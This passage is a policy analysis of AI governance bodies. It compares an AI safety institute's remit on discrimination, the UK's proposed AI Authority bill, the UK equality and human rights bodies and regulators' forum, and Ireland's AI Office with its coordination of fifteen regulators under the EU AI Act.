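There are good practical reasons to keep rights work out of a safety body. Safety tests and discrimination cases need different staff and involve different organisations, since only a few companies build frontier models but thousands of employers, banks and agencies use AI to make decisions. A body that handled complaints would receive new ones every day, which could crowd out preparation for a disaster. An institute as small as Australia's could easily do both jobs badly.

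The counterargument is that discrimination is a safety failure for the people it harms. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Thematic report on AI and racial discrimination* (2025) called for stronger safeguards because AI can reinforce existing racism. Finlay points out that AI can affect whether someone gets a job interview, receives a service or is "flagged as a risk". Robodebt shows how serious such harm can be even with very simple technology. It took money from hundreds of thousands of people, so it would count as unsafe even under NIST's fairly narrow definition, which includes harm to property.

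The reply is right about the harm, but it does not show that one body should handle all of it. Robodebt involved no frontier model and no AI developer, so even excellent model testing would have missed it. Adding "human rights" to a testing institute's remit would not have helped unless the institute could also inspect government departments. The commission itself argued that a new office should not promote innovation because it should do work that others neglect. By that reasoning, a modern safety institute could leave discrimination cases to the commission, if the commission had the money and technical help to pursue them.

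Bias testing is different because it relies on access and skills that a safety institute already has. Staff with access to a model can test whether it ranks equally qualified job applicants differently when an application mentions a disability. The extra cost would be modest compared with setting up a second laboratory. This would be a sensible middle course between ignoring rights and handling every complaint, because the institute would not have to decide whether a particular employer had broken the law.

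### Links between a safety body and disability bodies

A safety body first has to choose the right partners. The Disability Discrimination Commissioner can advise on rights and knows the complaints system. The National Disability Insurance Agency knows which services and devices people use, but it is a government agency whose own decisions may need scrutiny. Disabled people's organisations can report problems that both have missed. In 2026 the industry department consulted the department responsible for disability policy, but such consultation is not a substitute for working with these partners.

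A seat on an advisory council would let these partners comment before the safety body sets its priorities. The 2021 report suggested ten public offices and agencies for the council, including the Human Rights Commission, but no disability organisation. One seat would not guarantee much influence, because the other members could outvote whoever held it and confidentiality rules could stop that person from warning the public.

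A legal duty to consult would reach more people. The act could require the safety body to seek disabled people's views before it adopts a standard or a test, and to publish its reasons if it rejects their advice. Without published reasons, consultation could become a formality. The government should also pay small organisations for their time, because the commission found that constant campaigning already exhausts many disabled people.

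Shared staff would help most with technical cases. An engineer from the institute could spend several months with the Disability Discrimination Commissioner examining a hiring tool that had drawn complaints. In return, a discrimination lawyer could help the institute design its bias tests. The engineer should not work on a complaint against the institute's own ministry. These exchanges would be hard to sustain if either body was short of staff.

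Separate funding would make a disability body less dependent on the safety institute's goodwill, because it could commission a test even when the institute had other priorities. The budget of Britain's equality regulator has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, according to Computer Weekly. The regulator says this is equivalent to a 35 percent cut. British regulators told a parliamentary committee that lack of money limits them more than lack of legal powers.

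A duty on the AI Safety Commissioner to pass findings to the Human Rights Commission may be the most useful link between the two bodies for someone rejected by a biased system, but the 2021 report does not propose one. The duty would need to protect genuine commercial secrets. The EU's AI Act instead gives rights bodies access to documents about certain AI systems.

In Australia, the commission could not order an employer to stop, even with a clear finding. At the time of the 2021 report, it was seeking powers to start its own investigations, issue compliance notices and apply to a court under discrimination law. With those powers, it could act on evidence from the institute without first finding a rejected applicant willing to sue.

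## The proposed UK AI Authority: coordination, test beds and public education in one body

In March 2023 a British government white paper left AI regulation to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. It gave the centre of government some supporting tasks, such as monitoring risks and helping companies to try out new products. Eight months later Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to give those tasks and several others to a new body, the AI Authority. The bill, which has not become law, would have combined coordination, test beds and public education in one organisation with almost no enforcement power.

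### The 2023 white paper

The white paper gave regulators five principles, which had no legal force, to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, so people can challenge a decision and have a mistake put right. A financial regulator would decide what fairness required of lending software, and a medicines regulator would decide what safety required of a diagnostic tool.

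Someone still had to notice when a problem fell between two regulators. Three years before the white paper, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, had considered this in a review of AI. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, the committee thought a new regulator would overlap with existing ones, but it doubted that regulators could cope without a central body to find the gaps and advise them. The white paper kept that work inside government.

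The table lists the white paper's main central tasks alongside the progress reported in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the technology department's response to its public consultation.

| Central task | Progress by February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Monitor risks across the economy | The department had recruited a team and planned to consult on a risk register |
| Help regulators act consistently | It published guidance, asked several regulators to explain their approach to AI by 30 April, and planned a steering committee with them |
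| Help innovators through test beds and sandboxes | Four regulators were piloting a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub |
| Educate businesses and the public | The summary of the response announced money for regulators' skills but no programme for the public |
| Watch for new developments | The Government Office for Science had prepared scenarios for AI in 2030, and the new safety institute was testing models |

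The government had therefore started on most of the list within a year, with public education as the main exception. DSIT said that four leading developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) supported the approach. But it also accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and it made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build the most capable models.

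None of the central tasks had a basis in law, so they depended on ministers' continuing interest. The steering committee and the risk team do not seem to have solved the coordination problem. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* still found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI".

### The bill, clause by clause

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, the text that Holmes introduced in November 2023, has nine clauses. Clause 1 would oblige a minister to create the AI Authority and give it eleven functions, many of which follow the white paper. The Authority would:

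- make sure that regulators take account of AI and treat it consistently, look for gaps between their responsibilities, and coordinate a review of laws such as those on product safety and privacy;
- monitor AI risks across the economy, watch for new trends, and judge how well the whole system works, including whether it supports innovation;
- support test beds and sandboxes that help companies get new technologies to market;
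- accredit independent auditors of AI systems;
- explain the rules to businesses and help individuals to express views on them;
- help British rules work alongside those of other countries.

Searching for gaps might have been the most useful of these tasks. In oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within its online safety powers (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). An Authority with a duty to look for such gaps could have raised this one earlier, although only Parliament or ministers could have closed it.

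Clause 2 would put the white paper's five principles into law, but the Authority would only have to "have regard" to them, meaning it must consider them but may still decide otherwise. The clause adds that businesses should test AI thoroughly, and that AI should be inclusive by design and meet the needs of disabled people, older people and people on low incomes. Any restriction should be proportionate to its benefits, taking account of Britain's competitiveness. The bill does not name any disability or human rights body that the Authority must consult on these principles.

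Clause 3 requires the Authority to build sandboxes with existing regulators. Companies would test products on real consumers, on a small scale and with a clear objective, and would get help choosing safeguards. The clause defines a sandbox in terms taken from financial regulation. Sandboxes are open to "authorised firms", firms that need authorisation, and technology companies that work with firms doing regulated activities. A start-up that sells hiring software to shops might not qualify, unless a minister used the power in the same clause to change the definition.

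Clause 4 would make every business that develops, deploys or uses AI appoint an AI officer to keep that use safe and free of discrimination. As drafted, this includes a corner shop with a chatbot on its website. Under clause 5, anyone who trains AI would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used and assure it that they had consent. Suppliers would have to label AI products and attach warnings, and businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems. In both clauses, the detailed duties depend on regulations that a minister would write later.

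Clause 6 gives the Authority a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI. Clause 7 defines AI as technology that perceives its surroundings through data, interprets that data using processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. The income averaging used in Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside that definition. The last two clauses cover regulations and the bill's geographical reach.

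### Powers the Authority would have lacked

The bill requires the Authority to "ensure alignment" between regulators but gives it no means of doing so. The Authority could not instruct a regulator, demand its documents or decide which of two regulators should take a case. The bill also gives it no role in handling complaints and no power of its own to fine a company or stop it using a harmful system. Clause 8 would have allowed ministers to add offences and fines later, through regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament.

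This was partly deliberate. Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, assured peers at the bill's second reading that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". A small coordinator can still be effective if regulators have to answer its questions. One extra clause could easily have required them to share information and to give public reasons for rejecting the Authority's advice.

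The Authority's independence was also weak. Ministers could change its functions or dissolve it if both Houses agreed, after consulting whomever the ministers thought appropriate. The bill has no rules on who appoints the head, how long the head serves or how much funding the body gets. The need for Parliament's consent is some protection, and more than the AI Security Institute has. Lord Tarassenko warned in a debate on 4 June 2026 that a future government could repurpose or close the institute overnight, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary proceedings. He had drafted his own bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, but it did not win a place in the ballot for debating time.

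The Authority would also have had to help companies bring AI to market while accrediting the auditors who check it. If a product from one of its sandboxes later failed an audit, the Authority would have had some reason to doubt the auditor before doubting the product.

### From the first bill to the 2026 debates

Peers debated the bill on 22 March 2024, skipped its committee stage and gave it a third reading on 10 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Lord Leong, speaking for the Labour opposition, saw a consensus that Britain needed some kind of AI regulation, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. The bill was about to go to the House of Commons when the July 2024 general election stopped it, Holmes wrote in Computer Weekly's *Our data, our decisions, our AI future*.

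He reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. The text was unchanged, according to the lawyer Whittaker in *AI Regulations for the UK?*. This time it did not reach a second reading. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* lists it as still before Parliament with no further stage scheduled. But private members' bills lapse when a session ends, and a new session opened in May 2026, so someone would have to introduce it again. Even then, such bills very rarely become law without government support.

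Holmes has continued to press for a law. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) called for a cross-cutting bill based on principles and outcomes. In June he opened the debate at which Tarassenko spoke, telling peers that AI was rejecting young job applicants who did not know it had been involved and would have little redress if they did.

Two former Conservative ministers opposed a single regulator. Lord Harper preferred a short act requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles and balance them against their growth duties (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Markham thought no single body could act across health, education, defence and the media. Another Conservative expected extra rules to favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over small competitors.

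These are good objections to a regulator of every use of AI, but they apply less to the Authority, which would have left each regulator in charge of its own field. The objection about small companies applies more strongly to clause 4, because the clause makes no exception for size.

The minister replied that regulators know their sectors best and that the government would regulate most AI at the point of use. In January the government had asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI, and a planned bill would create powers for sandboxes across the economy. When a peer asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, she answered mainly that consistency is not always the first priority. That may be true of two sectors with different risks, but it does not help a person whose problem no regulator covers. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*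 (2026), the minister said at question time in July that the government would look for gaps in the law and act if necessary. The Holmes bill would have given that job permanently to a named body.

### Skills funding and public education

The bill gives the Authority the modest educational task of explaining the rules and helping people take part in shaping them. It gives the Authority no money for training courses, university places or schools. A government could add these, as some countries have done with their own AI bodies.

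One reason to give the same body an education role is that regulation depends on skills. The minister told the June debate that effective regulation must go together with a workforce and regulators who understand the risks. A central body that monitors AI across the economy would see which mistakes recur, and could teach people about them sooner than a college that relies on news reports. It could also train regulators' staff, whose needs vary widely. Ofcom told the human rights committee that it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, which few smaller regulators could match.

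Another reason is that people can use their rights only if they know about them. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave the committee the example of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. He had great difficulty finding out how to get the problem fixed, and could afford a court case only because the EHRC supported him.

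The first reason to leave skills to education departments and skills agencies is the size of the programmes, as it is in Australia. The British government says it is improving the skills of 10 million workers, and it is investing in AI skills through colleges and universities. If a small coordinator funded such programmes, managing the grants would probably take more of its time than looking for gaps between regulators, and colleges and companies would lobby it for money.

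In July a Labour peer asked ministers to teach primary and secondary pupils how to use AI safely. Schools would have to shorten other lessons to make room, and the education department is better placed than an AI body to decide which ones. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also run their own school systems, whereas the Holmes bill would have set up one Authority for all four nations.

Expertise in AI also does not solve the hardest problem in training. Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues pointed out in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, their evidence to the human rights committee, that many jobs lost to AI may have no AI job to replace them. Some people who lose their jobs may not be qualified for highly skilled AI work even after retraining. They need careers advice, income support and courses in many subjects, which employment and skills agencies already provide. The government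 is separately setting up an AI Economics Institute to advise on the labour market.

Funding skills programmes also creates a conflict of interest. These programmes usually measure success by how many people take up a technology, so a body that funds them has a reason to play down reports that might discourage people from using it.

The Authority should therefore handle public education about AI decisions and complaints, because that work draws directly on what it learns from regulators. It should leave skills funding to the agencies that already run courses and advise them on course content. The bill's narrow wording fits this division fairly well, though it should have mentioned complaints.

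### The equality commission and the human rights committee

The EHRC enforces the Equality Act in Great Britain and is the national human rights institution for England and Wales. It can act against employers and companies under the Equality Act, which also covers disability, but the Human Rights Act binds only public bodies. Stephenson told the human rights committee that the EHRC can examine the data behind a system that appears to discriminate.

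But the commission's budget was frozen at £17.1 million, which in 2012 was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The commission has since taken on more work, such as reports on the gender pay gap, and expected only a small rise for 2026–27. The budget covers every kind of discrimination and rights case, yet it is less than a third of the AI Security Institute's annual funding. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI needs before its 2025 spending review, but according to Stephenson it did not do so with the EHRC.

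In its response to the 2023 white paper, the commission had already predicted that the system would fail unless the government funded regulators to carry it out, Computer Weekly reported. It also thought the five principles put too little emphasis on equality and human rights, according to Local Government Lawyer. Fairness is one of the principles, but a regulator could read it as fair treatment of customers in general and never check results by race, sex or disability.

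In February 2026, Stephenson called the question of a dedicated AI regulator a live debate and said the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together. She saw more need for extra regulation or support in areas such as social security. The tax authority had used data to look for people who wrongly claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but 63 percent of those in the cases it pursued had not left for good. Some had come home across the Irish land border, where the data did not record their return. With more money, the commission would examine such systems and look for benefits of AI, including assistive technology for disabled people.

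Stephenson had an obvious interest in asking for money, but her argument is sound. Even if a new Authority had told the EHRC about a suspicious hiring tool, the EHRC would still have needed lawyers and technical staff to act on the information.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, can question ministers and publish recommendations but can't decide cases. It considered itself well placed to examine AI because its remit, like AI, crosses many fields. It began its inquiry in July 2025 and took evidence from regulators, companies, researchers and campaigners over ten hearings.

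The committee's conclusion went well beyond the EHRC's. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single, independent statutory body that would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions. It would also be the central point of contact for anyone with concerns about AI. High-risk systems would need approval before release, which none of the three regulators at the February hearing had the power to require. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the body could take systems off the market. Some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions, would be illegal.

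Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which do much good but no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, suggested electricity as another comparison. Countries leave the uses of a general-purpose technology like that to the sectors where it has most effect, rather than regulating it in one place. Each comparison suits a different part of the subject. A developer can submit a frontier model for approval much as a drug company submits a medicine, but thousands of employers and agencies then use the model in ways that the approval could not foresee.

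A strong AI regulator would also overlap with the EHRC in every discrimination case that involves AI. Parliament would have to say which leads, or each could wait for the other to act on a rejected applicant's case. One workable rule would be for the AI regulator to examine the system and the EHRC to bring the case.

A witness on the government's side defended the present arrangement in evidence published by UK Parliament, telling the committee that responsibility under existing laws is the same whether a system uses AI or older statistical methods, and that the priority is to build public bodies' ability to apply those laws. The government had until 14 November to answer the committee's report. It had not done so by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts complained to the prime minister.

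### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Regulators can also coordinate without a new body. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The arrangement is voluntary, and members keep their separate powers and budgets.

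A forum of this kind works best where two regulators often deal with the same problem. For example, websites that must keep children away from harmful material may use AI to estimate a visitor's age. Ofcom enforces the duty to protect children, while the ICO regulates the use of the personal data that the check collects. If their advice conflicted, a company that followed one regulator could break the law the other enforces. The two regulators talk often and share an office.

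The forum's AI and Digital Hub, the pilot in the government's 2024 response, offered companies advice from all four members. William Malcolm of the ICO told the human rights committee that companies in a sandbox run by one regulator sometimes complain because they want answers from every regulator involved. He saw promise in joint sandboxes, which the Authority was also meant to build.

The forum's main weakness is its membership, which is limited to four regulators. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly, and the government's January letters went to 19. The EHRC is not a member. Breeze said the forum had carried out a one-off project on fairness in AI, and that Ofcom's contacts with other regulators varied in intensity. Medicines, policing, benefits and employment also lie largely outside the members' fields, so the forum is least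 likely to notice gaps in the areas that concerned Stephenson most.

| | Holmes's AI Authority | The human rights committee's regulator | The DRCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Regulations under an act | An act | Agreement between regulators |
| Power over companies | None at first; ministers could create penalties | Codes, transparency rules and sanctions | None of its own; members use theirs |
| Help for innovators | Test beds and sandboxes | Not among its main tasks | Joint advice |
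| Place to raise a concern | None in the bill | A central contact point | The individual regulators |

Adding the EHRC to the forum, and funding the staff it needs to take part, would be a cheap first improvement and wouldn't require an act of parliament. Breeze said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to pass cases back to the regulators with the relevant expertise. The forum could then continue to handle frequent overlaps between its members, while the coordinator concentrated on the other regulators and the gaps.

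The public seems to want a stronger body. A peer said in the June debate that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had found that 89 percent of people support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Neither the forum nor the Authority as Holmes drafted it would be such a regulator.

### Coordination from the prime minister's office

While Parliament debated new bodies, ministers moved AI policy closer to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 24 July 2026 he launched an AI Taskforce, described in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. The taskforce works in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also took over responsibility for the AI Security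 Institute from the technology department.

The taskforce's job is to direct the government's AI strategy, spread AI through public services and "unlock growth". Ministers modelled it on the Vaccines Taskforce, which obtained Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. That unit had one product to buy and an urgent deadline, whereas an AI taskforce has to deal with hundreds of uses. The government should probably reject some of them, which may be difficult for a unit that ministers judge by how quickly AI spreads. The announcement did not give the taskforce a role in coordinating regulators, and it did not mention human rights.

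The AI Security Institute now belongs to the same office as a unit whose main purpose is promotion. Its directors may find it easier to reach the prime minister, as their November letter suggests. They may also face more pressure when a finding would delay a programme the taskforce wants.

On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office said its purpose was to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who decide on behalf of the whole government. It can settle a dispute between the education and technology departments over who pays for AI skills, which the Authority could not have done. A prime minister can also make every department act at once. Burnham asked for a rapid review of cyber defences across government after a recent attack on the work and pensions department that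 appeared to involve AI tools.

But ministers can't direct the daily decisions of independent regulators, and should not be able to stop the EHRC from investigating a ministry. A committee of ministers is also badly placed to judge AI in benefits, policing and tax, because its members run those services. The next prime minister can abolish the committee without asking Parliament.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, the government, rather than an independent body, would gain some of the powers that the Authority lacked.

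## Ireland's AI Office: a coordinating body for fifteen regulators

Ireland set up a statutory coordinator for AI, the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann), while British peers were debating whether to create one. The office has existed since 31 July 2026. It mainly helps fifteen existing authorities apply the EU's AI Act consistently, and it also promotes AI. It can't fine companies or give orders to the other authorities, so it must rely mostly on persuasion.

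### What the EU requires of each country

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices and sets strict rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and border control. The EU's own AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each country chooses the national authorities that do most of the other enforcement.

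Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a guide for members of the Irish parliament, explain what each country has to do:

- appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and enforces the rules, by 2 August 2025;
- appoint at least one notifying authority, which approves and supervises the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale, by the same date;
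- make one market surveillance authority the single point of contact;
- set penalties, also by 2 August 2025;
- list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, by 2 November 2024;
- open at least one regulatory sandbox.

Countries must also give their authorities enough money, equipment and skilled staff. The AI Act does not require a central AI office. Ireland added one because it had divided enforcement among so many regulators, whereas Spain set up a dedicated supervision agency.

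The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed its timetable. The table combines dates from Lynch and Davis and from the Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, such as inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
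| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement a year later |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Technical marks in AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
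| At least one national sandbox | 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Irish authorities can therefore already act against banned practices and undisclosed chatbots. The rules for high-risk systems, which cover most decisions that can deprive someone of a job or a university place, are at least a year away.

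### The Office's tasks

The Irish government decided in March 2025 to rely on regulators that already knew their sectors. It named the first authorities on 29 July 2025, four days before the EU's deadline, and added others through the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set the rules on investigations and fines almost a year late, in its *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026). The president signed the act on 21 July 2026, and nearly all of it took effect ten days later.

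The act gives the AI Office these main tasks:

- coordinate the authorities, help them share information and support their joint investigations;
- help them obtain technical, legal and regulatory expertise;
- promote AI innovation and AI literacy;
- make people more aware of how organisations use AI and of their rights under the AI Act;
- advise the enterprise minister on request.

The Office is also Ireland's single point of contact, so the European Commission, companies and the public can contact it first. It must keep a register of banned practices, serious incidents and certain high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The register must be "secure and accessible", but the act does not make clear whether the public may read it. If only officials can read it, the register will help regulators spot patterns but do little for someone who wants to know whether a system has harmed other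 people.

The duty on expertise could be the most useful of these tasks. The railway regulator and the office that surveys ships can't each hire a team of machine-learning engineers for the occasional case. A shared team would cost less. The Australian Human Rights Commission had a similar aim when it proposed a commissioner to train other regulators. The Office may hire consultants and borrow staff from elsewhere in the public sector, but its duty is only to "facilitate access" to expertise, which it could meet by providing a list of consultants. The act also sets no order of priority if several authorities need the same engineer at once.

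The Office must set up a cooperation forum to bring the authorities together. The act does not set how often the forum meets or require anyone to attend. The forum's members are the authorities that enforce the AI Act, so the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission has no right to a seat, just as Britain's equality regulator is outside the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Irish Office could easily invite the commission anyway.

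The Office's work on innovation and literacy is less clearly defined. The act provides no grants, university places or training courses. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment wrote in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) that part of the Office's role is to "drive AI innovation and adoption". The act mentions innovation and literacy but not adoption, and promoting adoption may conflict with the Office's task of telling people about their rights.

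The Office may also run a sandbox, and must involve the data protection regulator if companies use personal data in it. An early draft of the law gave small firms priority access. The final act leaves this out, although Lynch and Davis note that the EU requires it.

### Independence, staff and money

The act makes the Office independent, except that the enterprise minister can direct it in writing to follow a government policy on AI. The minister must put a copy of any direction before parliament. This power covers promotion, literacy and public awareness, but not coordination, information sharing, expertise or the procedure for fines.

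This division of the remit is sensible because a government can reasonably decide how much to promote AI but should not steer the body that organises investigations. Britain's Holmes bill had no such division. The Irish minister can add tasks by order, which either house of parliament can annul, but the act gives no similar power to remove tasks.

The minister has other means of control:

- **The board.** The minister appoints all seven members, and chose the first group without an open competition. Later members must come from a list that the state's recruitment service recommends. They serve for up to five years at a time and eight in total. The minister can remove a member if this is "necessary for the effective and efficient performance" of the board's oversight, after hearing the member's objections.
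- **The chief executive.** The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, but needs the minister's consent for the appointment. The minister chose the first one directly.
- **Staff.** The enterprise minister and the public expenditure minister must both approve the number of employees, their grades and their pay.
- **Money.** The two ministers decide each year how much to give the Office. The act sets no minimum and no fees from companies.

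The board has no seats reserved for a human rights body, a disability organisation or a trade union. The selection criteria need only take account of experience related to the Office's tasks. This could include human rights experience, but the criteria would also allow the selection of seven technologists and business people.

The first chief executive, Paul Byrne, has spent much of his career at regulators. He came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and was responsible there for education, innovation and AI. The department's announcement of his appointment gave no budget or staff number, so it did not show whether he would have the resources to do the job the act describes.

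The act also limits what Byrne, as chief executive, can tell parliament. He must answer its committees' questions about the Office's spending and administration, but may not give them an opinion on the merits of government policy. If he came to think that Irish policy left people at risk, he could tell the minister but not a committee. A human rights institution that met the Paris Principles could publish such a view.

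The enterprise minister, who decides the Office's budget, is also one of the fifteen authorities it has to coordinate.

### What stays with the fifteen authorities

Lynch and Davis list the authorities, which fall into five rough groups:

- **Markets and media:** the Central Bank, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Commission for Communications Regulation and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
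- **Health and safety:** the Health and Safety Authority, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Health Service Executive.
- **Transport and utilities:** the Commission for Railway Regulation, the Marine Survey Office, the National Transport Authority, the transport minister and the Commission for Regulation of Utilities.
- **Data and work:** the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission.
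- **Industry:** the enterprise minister.

The Health Service Executive runs public health services. Depending on how the regulations divide the work, it could supervise systems that its own hospitals use.

Inspectors from the market surveillance authorities can enter business premises, copy records and demand passwords. They can even buy an AI product under a false identity to test it. They can order a company to correct a breach, take a dangerous product off the market or seize it. A fine takes longer:

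1. The inspector sends the company a notice of the suspected breach and considers its reply.
2. With the authority's consent, the inspector refers the case to the AI Office, which assigns an adjudicator from outside the authority.
3. The adjudicator decides whether the company probably broke the rules and, if so, sets the amount.
4. The authority adopts the finding, or rejects it if it isn't satisfied that a breach took place.
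5. The company can appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't, the authority must still ask the court to confirm the fine, which has no effect until then.

The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *What We Do*. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small firms. Fines for public bodies are capped at €1 million, and the money would stay within the state. Such a fine would do little to deter a department determined to run something like Australia's Robodebt scheme. An order to stop using the system would be a more serious threat.

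The AI Office nominates the adjudicators, whom the minister appoints, and may write the rules for their proceedings, but it has no say in the result. Its promotional task is therefore less of a problem than it would be if the office imposed fines itself.

Some of the fifteen can't yet use the procedure. The Central Bank and the consumer regulator have their own systems of fines, which the act extends to AI. The two ministers are not on the list of authorities that can refer a case. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the act into operation on 31 July, except for the entries for the media and data protection regulators.

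### When two authorities overlap

Suppose a bus company uses AI to watch its drivers for signs of tiredness. The system affects road safety, working conditions and personal data, so at least three authorities might have an interest in it.

The act leaves the market surveillance authorities to settle this among themselves. Any of them may sign a cooperation agreement with another, with the AI Office or with a listed rights body. The parties share information, and one can decline to act when satisfied that another is dealing with the case. They must publish the agreement, but an authority that ignores it keeps all its powers.

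The Office can bring the authorities together and offer an opinion, but the act's coordination provisions don't let it choose the lead authority. The minister can't make that choice by directing the Office either, because coordination is exempt from such directions.

The Office has slightly more influence when a complaint is first made. Anyone can complain to the Office that a company has broken the AI Act. After a first assessment, the Office may forward the complaint to the authority it thinks suitable. That authority can investigate, dismiss the complaint as trivial, pass it to another authority or take no further action. Several authorities could pass on a difficult complaint without any of them investigating it.

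Cooperation agreements work best when two regulators both want a case, since each gains from avoiding duplicated work, and help less when neither wants it. To address this, the act could have let the Office name a lead authority if the regulators had not agreed on one within, say, a month. The sectoral regulators would still have made all decisions on the case itself.

Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported a government plan to make the Office a market surveillance authority as well. This could be a formality, because the EU requires the single point of contact to be one. It could also allow the Office to investigate cases that fall outside every sector. The Office would need a further change in the law to seek fines in those cases, because the act does not include it among the authorities that can refer a case to an adjudicator.

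### Article 77 and the nine rights bodies

Article 77 of the AI Act is the main link between AI enforcement and human rights bodies. It applies to high-risk systems in listed fields such as employment and education. A rights body can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to create or keep about such a system, if it needs them for its work. The documents must be in accessible language and format. They can show how the developer tested the system and on which groups.

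In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission wanted rights bodies to send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which would get missing documents from the company. The Irish government drafted its act before the Omnibus took effect, on the assumption that the rights body would make the request itself and inform the authority. Going through the authority could spare a small rights body a dispute with a company's lawyers, but the body would have to wait for another regulator to act. The government promised a further law in autumn 2026 to deal with the Omnibus changes.

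If the documents don't settle whether a system violates someone's rights, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to test it. Under Article 77 as the EU adopted it in 2024, the authority then had to organise the test. The Irish act seems to give the authority more choice. The authority must consider the request and tell the rights body what it proposes to do, but has to organise a test only if it has proposed one. EU law prevails over national law where they conflict, though a rights body might have to go to court to establish that.

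When a company reports a serious incident involving fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must in turn inform the rights bodies. The 2021 Australian proposal included no such duty.

The Irish list has nine bodies:

- the Electoral Commission (An Coimisiún Toghcháin);
- the media regulator (Coimisiún na Meán);
- the Data Protection Commission;
- the Environmental Protection Agency;
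- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman;
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission;
- the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public services;
- the Ombudsman for Children;
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces.

The media and data protection regulators are also market surveillance authorities, so they have their own enforcement powers. The other seven depend on Article 77, which gives them access to information but no new power to fine a company or stop a system. The Irish act provides no money for the extra work. An ombudsman's office with no technical staff may struggle to understand several hundred pages of test results. The AI Office could help, but its duty to supply expertise covers only the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

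### Disability and the missing authority

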